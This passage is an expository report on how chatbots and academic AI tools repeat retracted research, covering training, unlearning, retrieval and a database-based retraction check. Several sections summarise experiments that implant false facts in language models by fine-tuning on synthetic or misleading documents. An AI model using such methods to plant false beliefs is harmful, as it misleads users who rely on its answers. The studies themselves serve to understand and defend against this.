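Several of the tests used famous papers, and few retractions get as much publicity as these did. Thelwall and colleagues chose the 250 with the most online attention out of about 56,700 retracted or questioned papers, then dropped those without usable abstracts. Labenbacher and colleagues took ten of their 15 papers from Retraction Watch's *top 10 most highly cited retracted papers*, which includes Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between childhood vaccines and autism.

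Thelwall chose famous papers because models were most likely to have learned about their retractions. On that reasoning, models should recognise even fewer than 12% to 18% of ordinary retractions from memory. But a famous paper's claims also appear in far more places, which makes a model more likely to repeat them. Obscure retracted papers may do little harm because chatbots seldom bring them up, so results for famous papers could overstate how often people encounter retracted claims.

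The stem cell papers came from a PubMed search and were probably more typical than the famous ones. ChatGPT-4o mentioned the retraction in about 62% of the answers that used one of them, whereas GPT-4o mini never mentioned it for the famous papers. Fame can't explain this difference, since it should have made the famous papers' retractions more likely to be mentioned. More likely explanations are that GPT-4o is a larger model, that it may have been reading the pages marked as retracted online, and that it was asked to find a particular study.

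### Newer models

Most of these results come from models older than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they may not describe the chatbots people use now. OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for comment on the findings. In June 2025 Thelwall and colleagues found no mention of retractions in OpenAI's help pages. Its support chatbot told them that ChatGPT "does not automatically detect or handle retracted articles", though an automated reply is weak evidence of how the product works.

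Labenbacher and colleagues tested both generations, and the newer one was only slightly better. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers, compared with six for ChatGPT 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both versions put three retracted papers into topic overviews without a warning. The test used the free versions, and paid ones may search more thoroughly.

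None of the larger tests covers a model released in 2026. Thelwall's 2026 study and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) both used models from 2025. The second paper gives an example of a small version of Olmo 3 confidently repeating an outdated scientific claim.

The most recent evidence comes from two spot checks that McIntosh and Agrawal published in October 2026. When they asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended the food study mentioned earlier, by the former Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink, which had been retracted in 2017. ChatGPT called the study "the most directly relevant" and noted that it was peer-reviewed. They also asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation"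 to use, although the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data.

Two examples can't establish a failure rate, and McIntosh and Agrawal don't report which version of ChatGPT they used or how many other questions they tried. But their questions asked for trustworthy research on a topic without quoting a retracted paper's conclusion, so they were closer to ordinary use than the stem cell questions. One retraction was more than nine years old and the other more than two, so ChatGPT's training cutoff is unlikely to explain the failures.

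## How training stores false findings, and whether they can be removed

ChatGPT's recommendation of Wansink's retracted soy study may have come from a web search, but training alone could also produce it, because training gives false sentences in the corpus the same weight as true ones.

### Why retraction notices have little effect

A model learns to predict what comes next from the words before it. Suppose a corpus contains 200 passages that open with something like "Drinking apple cider vinegar every day", and 190 go on to report weight loss while 10 question it. Training then pushes the model towards a 95% probability of reporting weight loss after those words.

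The journal's retraction notice opens with the article's title and the news that the journal has retracted it, so adding the notice to the corpus mainly teaches the model what to write after similar openings. The other 200 passages haven't changed, so 95% is still the best prediction after "Drinking apple cider vinegar every day".

Models carry some information from one context to another, so training on a retraction notice can have some effect. But the notice is a single short text, and it may not restate the paper's claim. This may be why the models Thelwall tested denied more than 80% of retractions that were old enough to be in their training data. A retraction after the training cutoff can't affect the weights.

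Even text that flatly denies a false claim may correct a model less than one would hope. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models often ignore the word "not". In 37% to 71% of cases, they gave the same answer to a question and to its negation, such as "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The study tested models that were already trained, so this is only a hint about how models learn from a sentence like "vinegar does not cause weight loss".

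### How repetition strengthens a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how much repetition a false claim needs before a model believes it. They further trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on AI-written documents that presented an invented fact as true, and did this separately for 24 such facts. A model counted as believing a fact if its answers and its work on related tasks were consistent with it.

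Models usually came to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. That is less than a millionth of Olmo 3's training corpus. A false claim might need more repetition in pretraining, though, where it is mixed with trillions of other tokens, often including text that contradicts it.

The variety of the training documents mattered as well as their number. Thousands of rewordings of one description were enough to make the model repeat a false fact when asked about it directly. Documents of many different kinds were much more effective at making it use the fact elsewhere, for instance in an estimate that depended on it. A medical finding gets this kind of variety when it spreads from a trial to news stories, reviews and guidelines.

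Plausible falsehoods were easier to implant than absurd ones. Training readily implanted the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. It also implanted the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but the model's answers stopped reflecting that claim under some kinds of questioning. Most false medical findings are closer to the concrete example, because they concern a modest effect of a real treatment and nothing in basic science rules them out.

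More capable models may not fix this. Within several model families, training embedded the false facts at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. Extra reasoning time didn't help much either. Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These models came out in 2025 or earlier, and developers could train later ones to check what they have learned.

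### Retracted papers in an open corpus

Most developers don't publish their training data, so the clearest evidence that it includes retracted papers comes from open corpora. Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, includes academic papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* checked Dolma against the Retraction Watch Database and built a test from 91 Dolma papers that journals had retracted after 2024. The study chose these papers partly because they suited the test, so 91 isn't a count of all the retracted papers in Dolma.

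Showing that a particular model learned from these papers is harder. The researchers found that the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 predicted their test material from Dolma far better than material from papers published in 2025, with an average penalty of 0.24 for the Dolma material and 3.88 for the 2025 papers. But they had already removed questions that Olmo couldn't answer, which made the Dolma material look more familiar than it otherwise would have. Olmo 3's developers also collected their own academic PDFs, so the model probably saw most of these papers, but this is an inference.

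### What a small amount of false text can do

Retracted papers are a tiny part of any corpus, so their effect depends on how much false text it takes to change a model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied this with a false story about Australia's bushfires. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

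The researchers further trained an open model, Qwen3.5, on text in which 100 passages, 1.76% of the total, repeated the false story. For comparison, they trained other copies on text that replaced those passages with corrected versions of the posts or with neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

In 15 of 36 answers, the copies trained on the false posts said that police had arrested people for arson. Copies trained on the corrected posts said so in 3 of 36 answers, and copies trained on neutral text in 1 of 36. The rate for the false posts is uncertain because it varied across the three training runs, which gave 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Most of the requests never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 false claims came in response to those requests. The false claim was most frequent in public briefings, appearing in 7 of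 9.

Some answers no longer gave the figure of 183 but still described mass arrests. Similarly, a model's answers might leave out the 6 to 8 kg loss reported in the vinegar trial but still include the claim that vinegar causes weight loss. A test that searched the answers for the retracted number would miss that claim.

A share of 1.76% is far larger than the share of retracted papers in a real corpus, and the false text came at the end of training, so no later text could dilute it. The experiment shows that a hundred passages can have this effect under those conditions, but not that retracted papers have it at their natural frequency.

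Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a false answer leads to a bad decision. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each fact. The models assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one at least 95.8% of the time. Each model then played a game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with matched models trained on true statements.

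The false statements also caused other errors. In the game, Google's Gemma 2 was 88% accurate after training on true statements and 62% accurate after training on false ones, but the false capitals accounted for only about 10 points of that 26-point gap. Applying the rule to a mixture of true and false answers could produce a third city unrelated to either.

With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one came from those 15 cases. Asking a model directly about a claim can therefore overstate the claim's effect on its decisions or miss that effect. This is another reason to test chatbots on the advice they give, which none of the retraction tests did.

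General knowledge tests are a poor way to detect such changes. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on false text about the spleen, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell by 8.0 points. Training on true text about the spleen lowered the score almost as much, with a difference of only 0.2 points. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) similarly reports that directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights implanted false biomedical facts while performance on other biomedical tasks held up. That experiment used no training text, so it doesn't show how many false papers would have the same effect.

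### Filtering out retracted papers

The simplest remedy is to delete retracted papers before training. The Retraction Watch Database is public, and a developer could identify the papers to remove with the same matching that produced the 91-paper test. Deleting them should stop a model from learning details that appear only in those papers.

A filter can't catch papers that journals haven't yet retracted. The developer could run the filter again before training the next model, but that wouldn't change the current model's weights.

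Deleting a paper from the training data leaves its claim in the reviews, guidelines and news stories that repeat it and, by now, in papers that AI models helped to write.

A developer could also try to delete the reviews that used retracted trials, but this would soon do more harm than good. Most of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated held up without the retracted trials, so deleting them all would discard a lot of sound evidence.

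Filtering retracted papers out of the training data is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and does the model little harm. It is likely to work best on obscure papers, whose claims few other texts repeat. It would help least with famous ones, which a chatbot is more likely to bring up.

### Labelling false text

A developer could leave a retracted paper in the corpus with a warning at the top instead of deleting it. The model could then learn both the claim and the retraction. Slocum and colleagues tried something similar, with discouraging results.

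They put a notice at the start of every training document stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, which the trained model still treated as true. Making the notices more conspicuous didn't help.

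When the researchers asked the model whether a document with such a warning was trustworthy, it easily classified the document as untrustworthy. But training adjusts the weights to predict every word of the document, including the false statements after the warning. An adjustment that makes a false statement more probable after a warning will tend to make it more probable without one too.

Slocum and colleagues found that one kind of label did work. They began each training conversation with an instruction in which they listed the false facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true. The researchers suggest that the model had stored the false material as part of a role it was playing. The same instruction at the top of an ordinary document was only partly effective, which is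 a problem for anyone who wants to label journal articles.

Labels that identify a source may have little effect on what a model believes, either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. These changes made no clear difference to what the model believed. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to trust sources that have proved reliable, so the question is still open. But it would be unwise to assume that a model gives a claim more weight because it came from a careful journal.

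These experiments differ from pretraining in ways that could matter. The standard set-up used 40,000 documents about one false fact, with almost nothing to contradict them. In pretraining, a model would see retraction labels on thousands of unrelated papers, along with other texts disputing some of the same claims, and might learn what the labels imply. Given the experimental results, though, developers can't assume that it will.

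Rewriting may work better than labelling. In the bushfire experiment, training on corrected posts led to 3 false assertions in 36 answers, compared with 15 for the original posts. A developer could replace the abstract of the vinegar trial with a sentence such as "A 2024 trial reported large weight losses, but the journal retracted it after statisticians could not reproduce the results." Training would then reward the model for predicting a true statement, and the retraction would appear alongside the claim.

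Neither team tried this with scientific papers, and it would have to happen before the model learned the original claim. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the true capitals, the models gave correct answers again but still made some of the bad decisions.

### Adding null results

Filtering and labelling deal only with papers that shouldn't have been published. To account for unpublished studies, a developer would have to add null results to the corpus, for example from trial registers.

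A few register entries won't balance published findings that other texts have repeated many times. In the earlier example of 1,000 studies, half of them positive, journals publish 450 positive studies and 50 null ones. If each published study leads to ten passages in the corpus, counting news stories and reviews, the corpus has 4,500 positive passages and 500 null ones. Adding one register entry for each of the 500 unpublished studies (50 positive and 450 null) lowers the positive share only from 90% to 83%, although the corpus now covers every study. The developer would have to repeat each register entry ten times to bring the share down to the true 50%.

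Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers had never written up about two-thirds of the null results. Lee also warns against treating all recorded failures alike. A large, careful trial that finds no effect is evidence about the treatment, while a trial that failed because it was too small or badly run mostly shows how not to run trials. Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of failure occurred.

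In the best-known experiment on training with failures, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, 2025) started with a language model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. It had learned from US patents, which mostly record reactions that worked. The researchers then compared two ways of training it further. One was ordinary fine-tuning on successful reactions only. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a second program, trained to tell successes from failures, scored the model's predictions, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely.

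| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning (successes only) | Reinforcement learning (successes and failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes, 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes, 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

The figures are the share of successful reactions in a separate test set for which the model predicted the right product. With only 22 successes to train on, ordinary fine-tuning did not improve the model, while the method that used failures raised its accuracy by almost 4 points. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning did better than that method. The extra 198 successes raised accuracy by nearly 14 points, so one success improved the model far more than one failure did.

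These data came from a computational method that predicts where molecules react. The gains were smaller on real laboratory data. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% in one comparison where the model had few successes to learn from, and from 87.7% to 89.1% when it had all of them.

Lee presents the chemistry result as early support for training on failures in general, but failures helped the chemistry model when successes were scarce, and in the medical literature successes are plentiful and failures are missing. The chemistry work also aimed to predict successful reactions better. Toniato and colleagues didn't measure whether training on failures stops a model from expecting success too often, which would be the goal in medicine.

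Lee proposes a more relevant test, in which models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Some models would also be given records of related trials, either only the successes, only the failures, or both. Lee expects the successes alone to make predictions worse. Because the records would be in the prompt, the test would show whether including failures there helps, but not whether adding them to a training corpus does. Training a model directly on probability forecasts is another possible way to reduce overoptimism.

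*Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes the lack of published negative results in chemistry as a known limitation. It recommends electronic lab notebooks that store every result in a standard format, so researchers don't have to write a paper about each failure.

### Unlearning retracted claims

Filtering, labelling and adding null results all require a developer to change the data before training a model. Unlearning tries to remove a claim from a model that has already learned it. The Dolma researchers created SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests how well this works for scientific claims, including 141 from the 91 retracted papers.

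They used GPT-5 to extract the claims and write up to eight questions about each one. The questions were multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank, or about whether a stated reason explains a stated fact. They divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. If unlearning with one set removes a claim, the model should also fail the questions about it in the other set. If it fails only the questions used for unlearning, it has probably just learned to avoid certain answers.

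Unlearning reverses ordinary training for the chosen claims. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the expected answer to a question. The procedure adjusts the weights to minimise

(average of log *p* over questions to forget) − λ × (average of log *p* over questions to retain).

The first part gets smaller as the model gives less probability to the answers it should forget. The second gets smaller as the model gives more probability to the answers it should keep. Here, those answers came from other parts of the same papers and from papers they cited. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts.

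Without the second part, the procedure would have no natural stopping point. Each tenfold reduction in *p*, such as from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, lowers log *p* by about 2.3, and log *p* can fall without limit. Training can therefore keep improving the model's score while the changes to its weights damage everything else it has learned.

One method, gradient difference, applies this formula directly. Another, negative preference optimisation, compares *p* with the original model's probability and pushes less hard as *p* falls. With the researchers' settings, the push is about 40% as strong as at the start once *p* falls to a hundredth of its original value. They added a term for retained knowledge to this method too.

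The table gives the percentage of questions about retracted papers that each model answered exactly as expected, along with its MMLU score. "GD" is gradient difference and "NPO" is negative preference optimisation with the retention term.

| Model and method | Set 1 | Set 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before unlearning | 88 | 85 | 59 |
| – GD with set 1 | 45 | 78 | 59 |
| – GD with set 2 | 55 | 44 | 56 |
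| – NPO with set 1 | 63 | 75 | 55 |
| – NPO with set 2 | 86 | 83 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B before unlearning | 85 | 76 | 65 |
| – GD with set 1 | 68 | 75 | 65 |
| – GD with set 2 | 80 | 59 | 63 |
| – NPO with set 1 | 33 | 13 | 51 |
| – NPO with set 2 | 44 | 2 | 56 |

When the researchers applied gradient difference to Olmo using the questions in set 1, its score on those questions fell from 88% to 45%, but its score on other questions about the same claims fell only from 85% to 78%. For medical papers that had not been chosen for retraction, scores fell similarly, from 79% to 36% on the questions used and from 66% to 61% on the others. The researchers conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying claim in place.

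One exception in the table is gradient difference with set 2, which reduced Olmo's score on set 1 from 88% to 55% while lowering its MMLU score by less than 3 points. So forgetting can spread to questions that the procedure never used, though it is hard to predict when it will.

Negative preference optimisation suppressed both sets in Llama, but using it on set 1 lowered the model's MMLU score from 65% to 51%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Few developers would accept that loss to remove 141 claims.

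### Forgetting a claim and correcting it

Olmo's scores before unlearning are high partly because the researchers kept only questions it could already answer, so the scores don't measure how many retracted claims it had learned. The questions weren't selected this way for Llama, yet it also scored 85% and 76%. Llama may have learned the same claims from its own training data, or the wording of many questions may reveal the answer.

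Someone who knew nothing about the claims could probably guess about a third of the answers to these types of question, so a model that had simply forgotten the claims should score well above zero. Llama scored only 2% on set 2, so it had probably learned to avoid the expected answers or to reply in a form that the scoring rejected.

Results for a separate group of computer science papers suggest how this can happen. After gradient difference with set 1, Olmo got 68 of the 101 true/false questions in that set wrong, and none of the 101 in set 2. In an example from the paper, the answer to the first true/false question about a claim is "true" and the answer to the second is "false". If the answers are generally "true" in set 1 and "false" in set 2, Olmo could have produced both scores by answering "false" more often, without forgetting anything about the claims. Unlearning with set 2 instead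 led to one error in set 1 and 50 in set 2.

Claims from widely cited papers seemed harder to remove. In the computer science group, papers for which forgetting spread to both sets tended to have fewer citations than the rest. The researchers think other texts reinforce the claims of highly cited papers, which would also limit what a filter can achieve. Citation counts only roughly measure how often a claim appears in a corpus, and the pattern didn't hold for every method.

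The experiments used small models and only 91 retracted papers, so larger models could respond differently. Better methods might also remove claims more cleanly. But the formula rewards a model for not giving an answer and never teaches it why the answer is unreliable, and better methods of forgetting won't fix that. If someone asks about the vinegar trial, the most useful reply is that the journal retracted it because statisticians couldn't reproduce the results. A model that had completely forgotten the trial couldn't give that reply from memory, and one that had learned to answer "false" might wrongly reply that vinegar has been shown not to work.

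## How retrieval brings in unreliable papers, and how to check them

Developers can't yet reliably remove a retracted claim from a trained model, but a search run when a user asks a question might correct it. The search can find a retraction notice published yesterday, but it can also find the retracted paper, and search systems often favour the paper over the notice.

### From question to answer

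Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Does apple cider vinegar reduce body weight?" Software turns the question into one or more queries and uses them to search an index, a catalogue of documents that may cover the open web or only scholarly papers. Many systems split long documents into passages, so a search can return one passage without the rest. Academic tools such as Elicit and Undermind search only titles and abstracts, according to Library Learning Space (2025).

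The system then ranks the passages by their similarity to the query. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If *q* is the query's list and *d* the passage's, the usual measure is

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line adjusts for the lists' lengths. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. In the simplest version, each number records whether a particular word occurs. The vinegar question has six words that matter (apple, cider, vinegar, reduce, body and weight), and three invented passages would score as follows.

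| Passage | Words shared with the question | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Apple cider vinegar reduces body weight in young adults | 6 of 8 | 0.87 |
| Apple cider vinegar and body composition: a null randomised trial | 4 of 8 | 0.58 |
| Statisticians could not reproduce the results and found irregular data | 0 of 6 | 0 |

Modern embeddings do better than this because they also capture related meanings, such as "body composition" and "weight". But similarity still measures only whether a passage is about the subject of the question, not whether it is reliable. The system puts the highest-ranked passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them.

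Information about a paper's retraction can be lost at several points before it reaches the user. The index may contain a copy saved before the retraction. The catalogue entry may have a retraction label that the system doesn't pass to the model with the abstract. The model may also receive the label but leave it out of the answer.

Catalogues record retractions much more reliably than the texts of the papers do. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked up 400 retracted papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. OpenAlex listed 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. The same study estimated that peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models, contains about 12,000 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A search tool that used such texts without the catalogue's labels could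 not warn users that the papers had been retracted.

### How a question selects its evidence

The vinegar question includes the hypothesis that vinegar reduces weight, and papers that support a hypothesis often state it in nearly the same words. A null result may appear under a more neutral title, or as one line in a paper about something else. The question therefore tends to match supportive papers more closely, even though the person asking wanted to know either way.

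The wording of a question can add to the effect of publication bias. In the earlier example, journals published 450 positive studies and 50 null ones. If a system picked ten of these 500 at random, it would pick no null results about 35% of the time. If the wording of the question made the system twice as likely to pick each positive study as each null one, the share of positive studies would rise from 90% to about 95%, and the system would pick no null results about 58% of the time. In those cases, every study given to the model would support the treatment, even though it failed in half of all the studies, published and unpublished.

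The factor of two is invented, and the real effect will vary with the topic and the search system. Guarding against it takes little work, though. The software can run a neutral query ("apple cider vinegar body weight randomised trial") along with others aimed at retractions or null results ("apple cider vinegar trial retracted" or "no effect"). It can also search trial registers, which list studies regardless of their results.

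### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye disease called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into chatbots. The disease supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens.

Her team published two blog posts about the disease on Medium on 15 March 2024, then two fake papers on a preprint server on 26 April and 6 May. The papers contained plenty of clues that they weren't real. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university didn't exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

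On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some questions named bixonimania, while others only mentioned discoloured eyelids and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalled that when she described only symptoms, the answers began with conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out the more likely causes and mentioned screens.

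A paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited a fake bixonimania preprint and described the disease as an emerging condition. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, and the preprint server has taken down both fake preprints.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data. She designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and was surprised that preprints had so much influence. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* also describes the project as a test of whether models trained on web data could filter out misinformation.

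The dates don't fit that explanation for the first answers. Neither preprint existed on 13 April, so the chatbots' information about the disease can only have come from the blog posts. Those were four weeks old, which is very little time to collect new pages, train a model on them and release it. Even Claude Fable 5.1, a much later model, came out about two months after its training data ended. Live web search is a far more likely source. A search for an invented word returns only the pages that use it, so two blog posts were enough to supply all the evidence.

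Other details point to search. Osmanovic Thunström told *Scientific American* that she noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the blogs. She also mentioned that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after *Nature* exposed the hoax in April 2026, although their developers may have intervened. Training could still have contributed to later answers, once web crawls had collected the preprints and the *Cureus* paper. Testing the same models with web search turned off would help separate the effects of search and training.

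In April 2024, a search system could have detected that its only sources for the disease were two recent blog posts and that no medical reference work had an entry for it. Filtering the training data would not have prevented that month's answers. Checking for a retraction would not have helped either, because there was nothing to retract yet.

### Tests of academic search tools

Tools built for researchers search scholarly papers instead of the whole web, which keeps out blog posts, but they have not handled retracted papers well. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes tests with two papers from 2020. One, about mentoring young scientists, was widely criticized before it was retracted. The other was quietly retracted in June 2021 after a reader spotted errors in the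 analysis. Apart from the retraction notice, Tay found only one Retraction Watch post and one brief PubPeer comment about it.

Tay turned the first paper's title into a question, and the tools easily found the paper. He also tried the "deep research" modes of general chatbots, which run many web searches and write a report.

| Tool | Well-known retraction | Little-known retraction |
|---|---|---|
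| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Warned | Warned |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Warned | No warning |
| Undermind | No warning | Warned |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |
| Elicit | Warned | Did not find the paper |
| SciSpace | No warning | Found it only after narrow filtering |
| Scite assistant | No warning | Used it only when forced to |

Ai2 ScholarQA seems to have relied on discussion of the first paper in other articles, and no other article discussed the second paper's retraction. Undermind's record of the second paper's title included the word "RETRACTED", but its record of the first paper's title did not. The deep research modes found the Retraction Watch post on the open web. Each tool's success therefore depended on where it happened to find the retraction. Tay suspects that some tools rank papers marked as retracted much lower, which would explain why three of them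 rarely brought up the second paper.

A test of two papers is small, but larger tests had similar results. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on the 21 retracted imaging papers from Gu's study. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch, and in August it cited only five of the papers.

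The three research tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested that summer also did badly. SciSpace included eight of the 15 retracted papers in topic overviews without a warning, and ScienceOS and Consensus each included six. The researchers suggest that such tools may rely on databases that aren't updated often enough.

*Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library at MSK, a New York cancer centre, describes how AI research tools handled one breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. SciSpace supplied an old PDF without a retraction notice. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the journal had retracted the paper, it replied that the paper didn't discuss this. Elicit's summary had no warning, although the full text behind it had "RETRACTED" stamped on every page.

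Uploaded files have the same problem. Tay gave a retracted paper to Google's NotebookLM, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to ChatGPT running o3, which could search the web. When he asked for a summary, none of them included a warning, even when the PDF had a large retraction stamp across its pages. NotebookLM detected the stamp only if he asked whether the paper had been retracted, which few people would think to ask about a paper they had chosen themselves.

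These tests date from 2025, but the October 2026 spot checks suggest that the problem persists in ChatGPT. It chose Wansink's retracted soy study, as one would expect a system that ranks by similarity to do, though McIntosh and Agrawal don't report whether it searched the web. Ranking by citations wouldn't have helped, because a paper keeps the citations it received before its retraction and can still look influential. The soy study has 94 citations, 19 of them from after its retraction, and the retracted TIGIT paper has 529.

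### A working check

Chatbots are poor at recognising retractions from memory, so a check has to use a database. The following procedure would run after the search and before the model writes its answer.

1. Find the paper's identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code registered with Crossref, and most medical ones also have a PubMed number. Software can usually read the DOI from a web page or the first page of a PDF. If there isn't one, it can compare the title, year and authors, with more risk of a mismatch.

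2. Look for notices in both Crossref and Retraction Watch. Crossref has included Retraction Watch's records in its free query service since 2025, and labels each record with its source. In its system a retraction notice has its own entry, with a field called "update-to" that gives the DOI of the retracted paper. Software should therefore search for notices that point to the paper as well as reading the paper's own entry.

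3. Read the type of notice and the reason. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation describes a downloadable file, updated every working day, that separates retractions from corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements, and lists reasons for each. The reason helps to show whether the finding itself is in doubt. If the journal has published a corrected version, as it did for PREDIMED, the answer should use that.

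4. Check the reviews and guidelines that the search has returned. Software can compare their reference lists with the same database. The University of Stirling's *New* library service already flags articles that cite retracted research. A citation doesn't prove that a review depends on the paper, since its authors may have cited a trial to explain why they left it out. If the review pooled the trial's data, someone has to repeat the calculation without it.

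5. Exclude the paper or attach a warning, and do the same for any conclusion that depends on it.

The fourth step would reveal that a journal had retracted one of the trials in the vinegar review by Castagna and colleagues. Looking up the review's own DOI wouldn't reveal this. Highly regarded reviews need the fourth step too. In June 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a new flagging system had found scores of retracted papers in Cochrane reviews.

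Checking several databases matters because none is complete. When Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023, Crossref's own records listed 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch listed 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Together they listed about 50,000 distinct retractions, so Crossref alone would have missed some 36,000 and Retraction Watch alone about 7,000. PubMed is incomplete too. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that PubMed marked as retracted 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that had a PubMed number.

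Even a perfect lookup would miss many unreliable sources. Some papers haven't been retracted yet, and others, like Study 329, may never be. Retraction Watch's records of corrections and expressions of concern are less complete than its records of retractions. Some entries have no DOI, and a preprint or repository copy may have a different DOI from the published article. News stories and blog posts have no entries. Checking the retrieved documents also doesn't stop the model from repeating a false claim from its weights.

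### Excluding a paper or flagging it

If a chatbot would otherwise use a retracted paper as evidence, excluding it is safer than including it with a warning, because the model could misread or omit the warning. In Tay's first test, Scopus AI left the retracted paper out of its results.

Misleading documents can also make a model less accurate than it would be without search. In tests of political fact-checking, every model did worse when given potentially misleading Reddit discussions than when it answered from its weights alone. People consistently did better than the models. A retracted paper may be even harder for a model to discount than a Reddit thread, because it looks like ordinary research.

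But excluding retracted papers can leave people uninformed. Someone who has read about the vinegar trial in a newspaper and asks a chatbot about it needs to learn that it was retracted. If the system has removed every mention of the trial, the model may rely on its training data, which could include the original headlines but no correction. Labenbacher and colleagues argue that research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or clearly flag them, while general chatbots may do better to flag them, since people sometimes have good reasons to ask about them.

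Flagging works only if the warning reaches the reader. Tay found that Scite and Primo labelled records correctly but still produced summaries without a warning. He recommends excluding retracted papers by default, with an option to include them for purposes such as historical research. When a retracted paper is included, ordinary software, not the language model, should add the word "retracted" to the citation, and the model should receive the retraction notice so that it can explain what went wrong. A system can combine exclusion and flagging by no longer using the paper to support claims while keeping the notice available for anyone who asks about it.

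*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well an AI system does this:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support).

If an answer cites nothing, the score's denominator is set to 1. An answer that relies on eight papers, one of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.875. Adding a warning or dropping the paper raises the score to 1. The score rightly doesn't penalise an answer for discussing a retraction. However, an answer with no citations also scores 1, as does one that relies on a review full of retracted trials, so the score would need to be paired with a measure of whether the answer was correct.

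### Spotting suspect papers before a retraction

Retractions take years, so it would help to identify unreliable papers sooner. One possible sign of an unreliable paper is that it cites work journals have already retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi tested this on 10.5 million biomedical papers, using only the citations and retractions on record in January 2024, and then checked which papers journals had retracted by October 2026.

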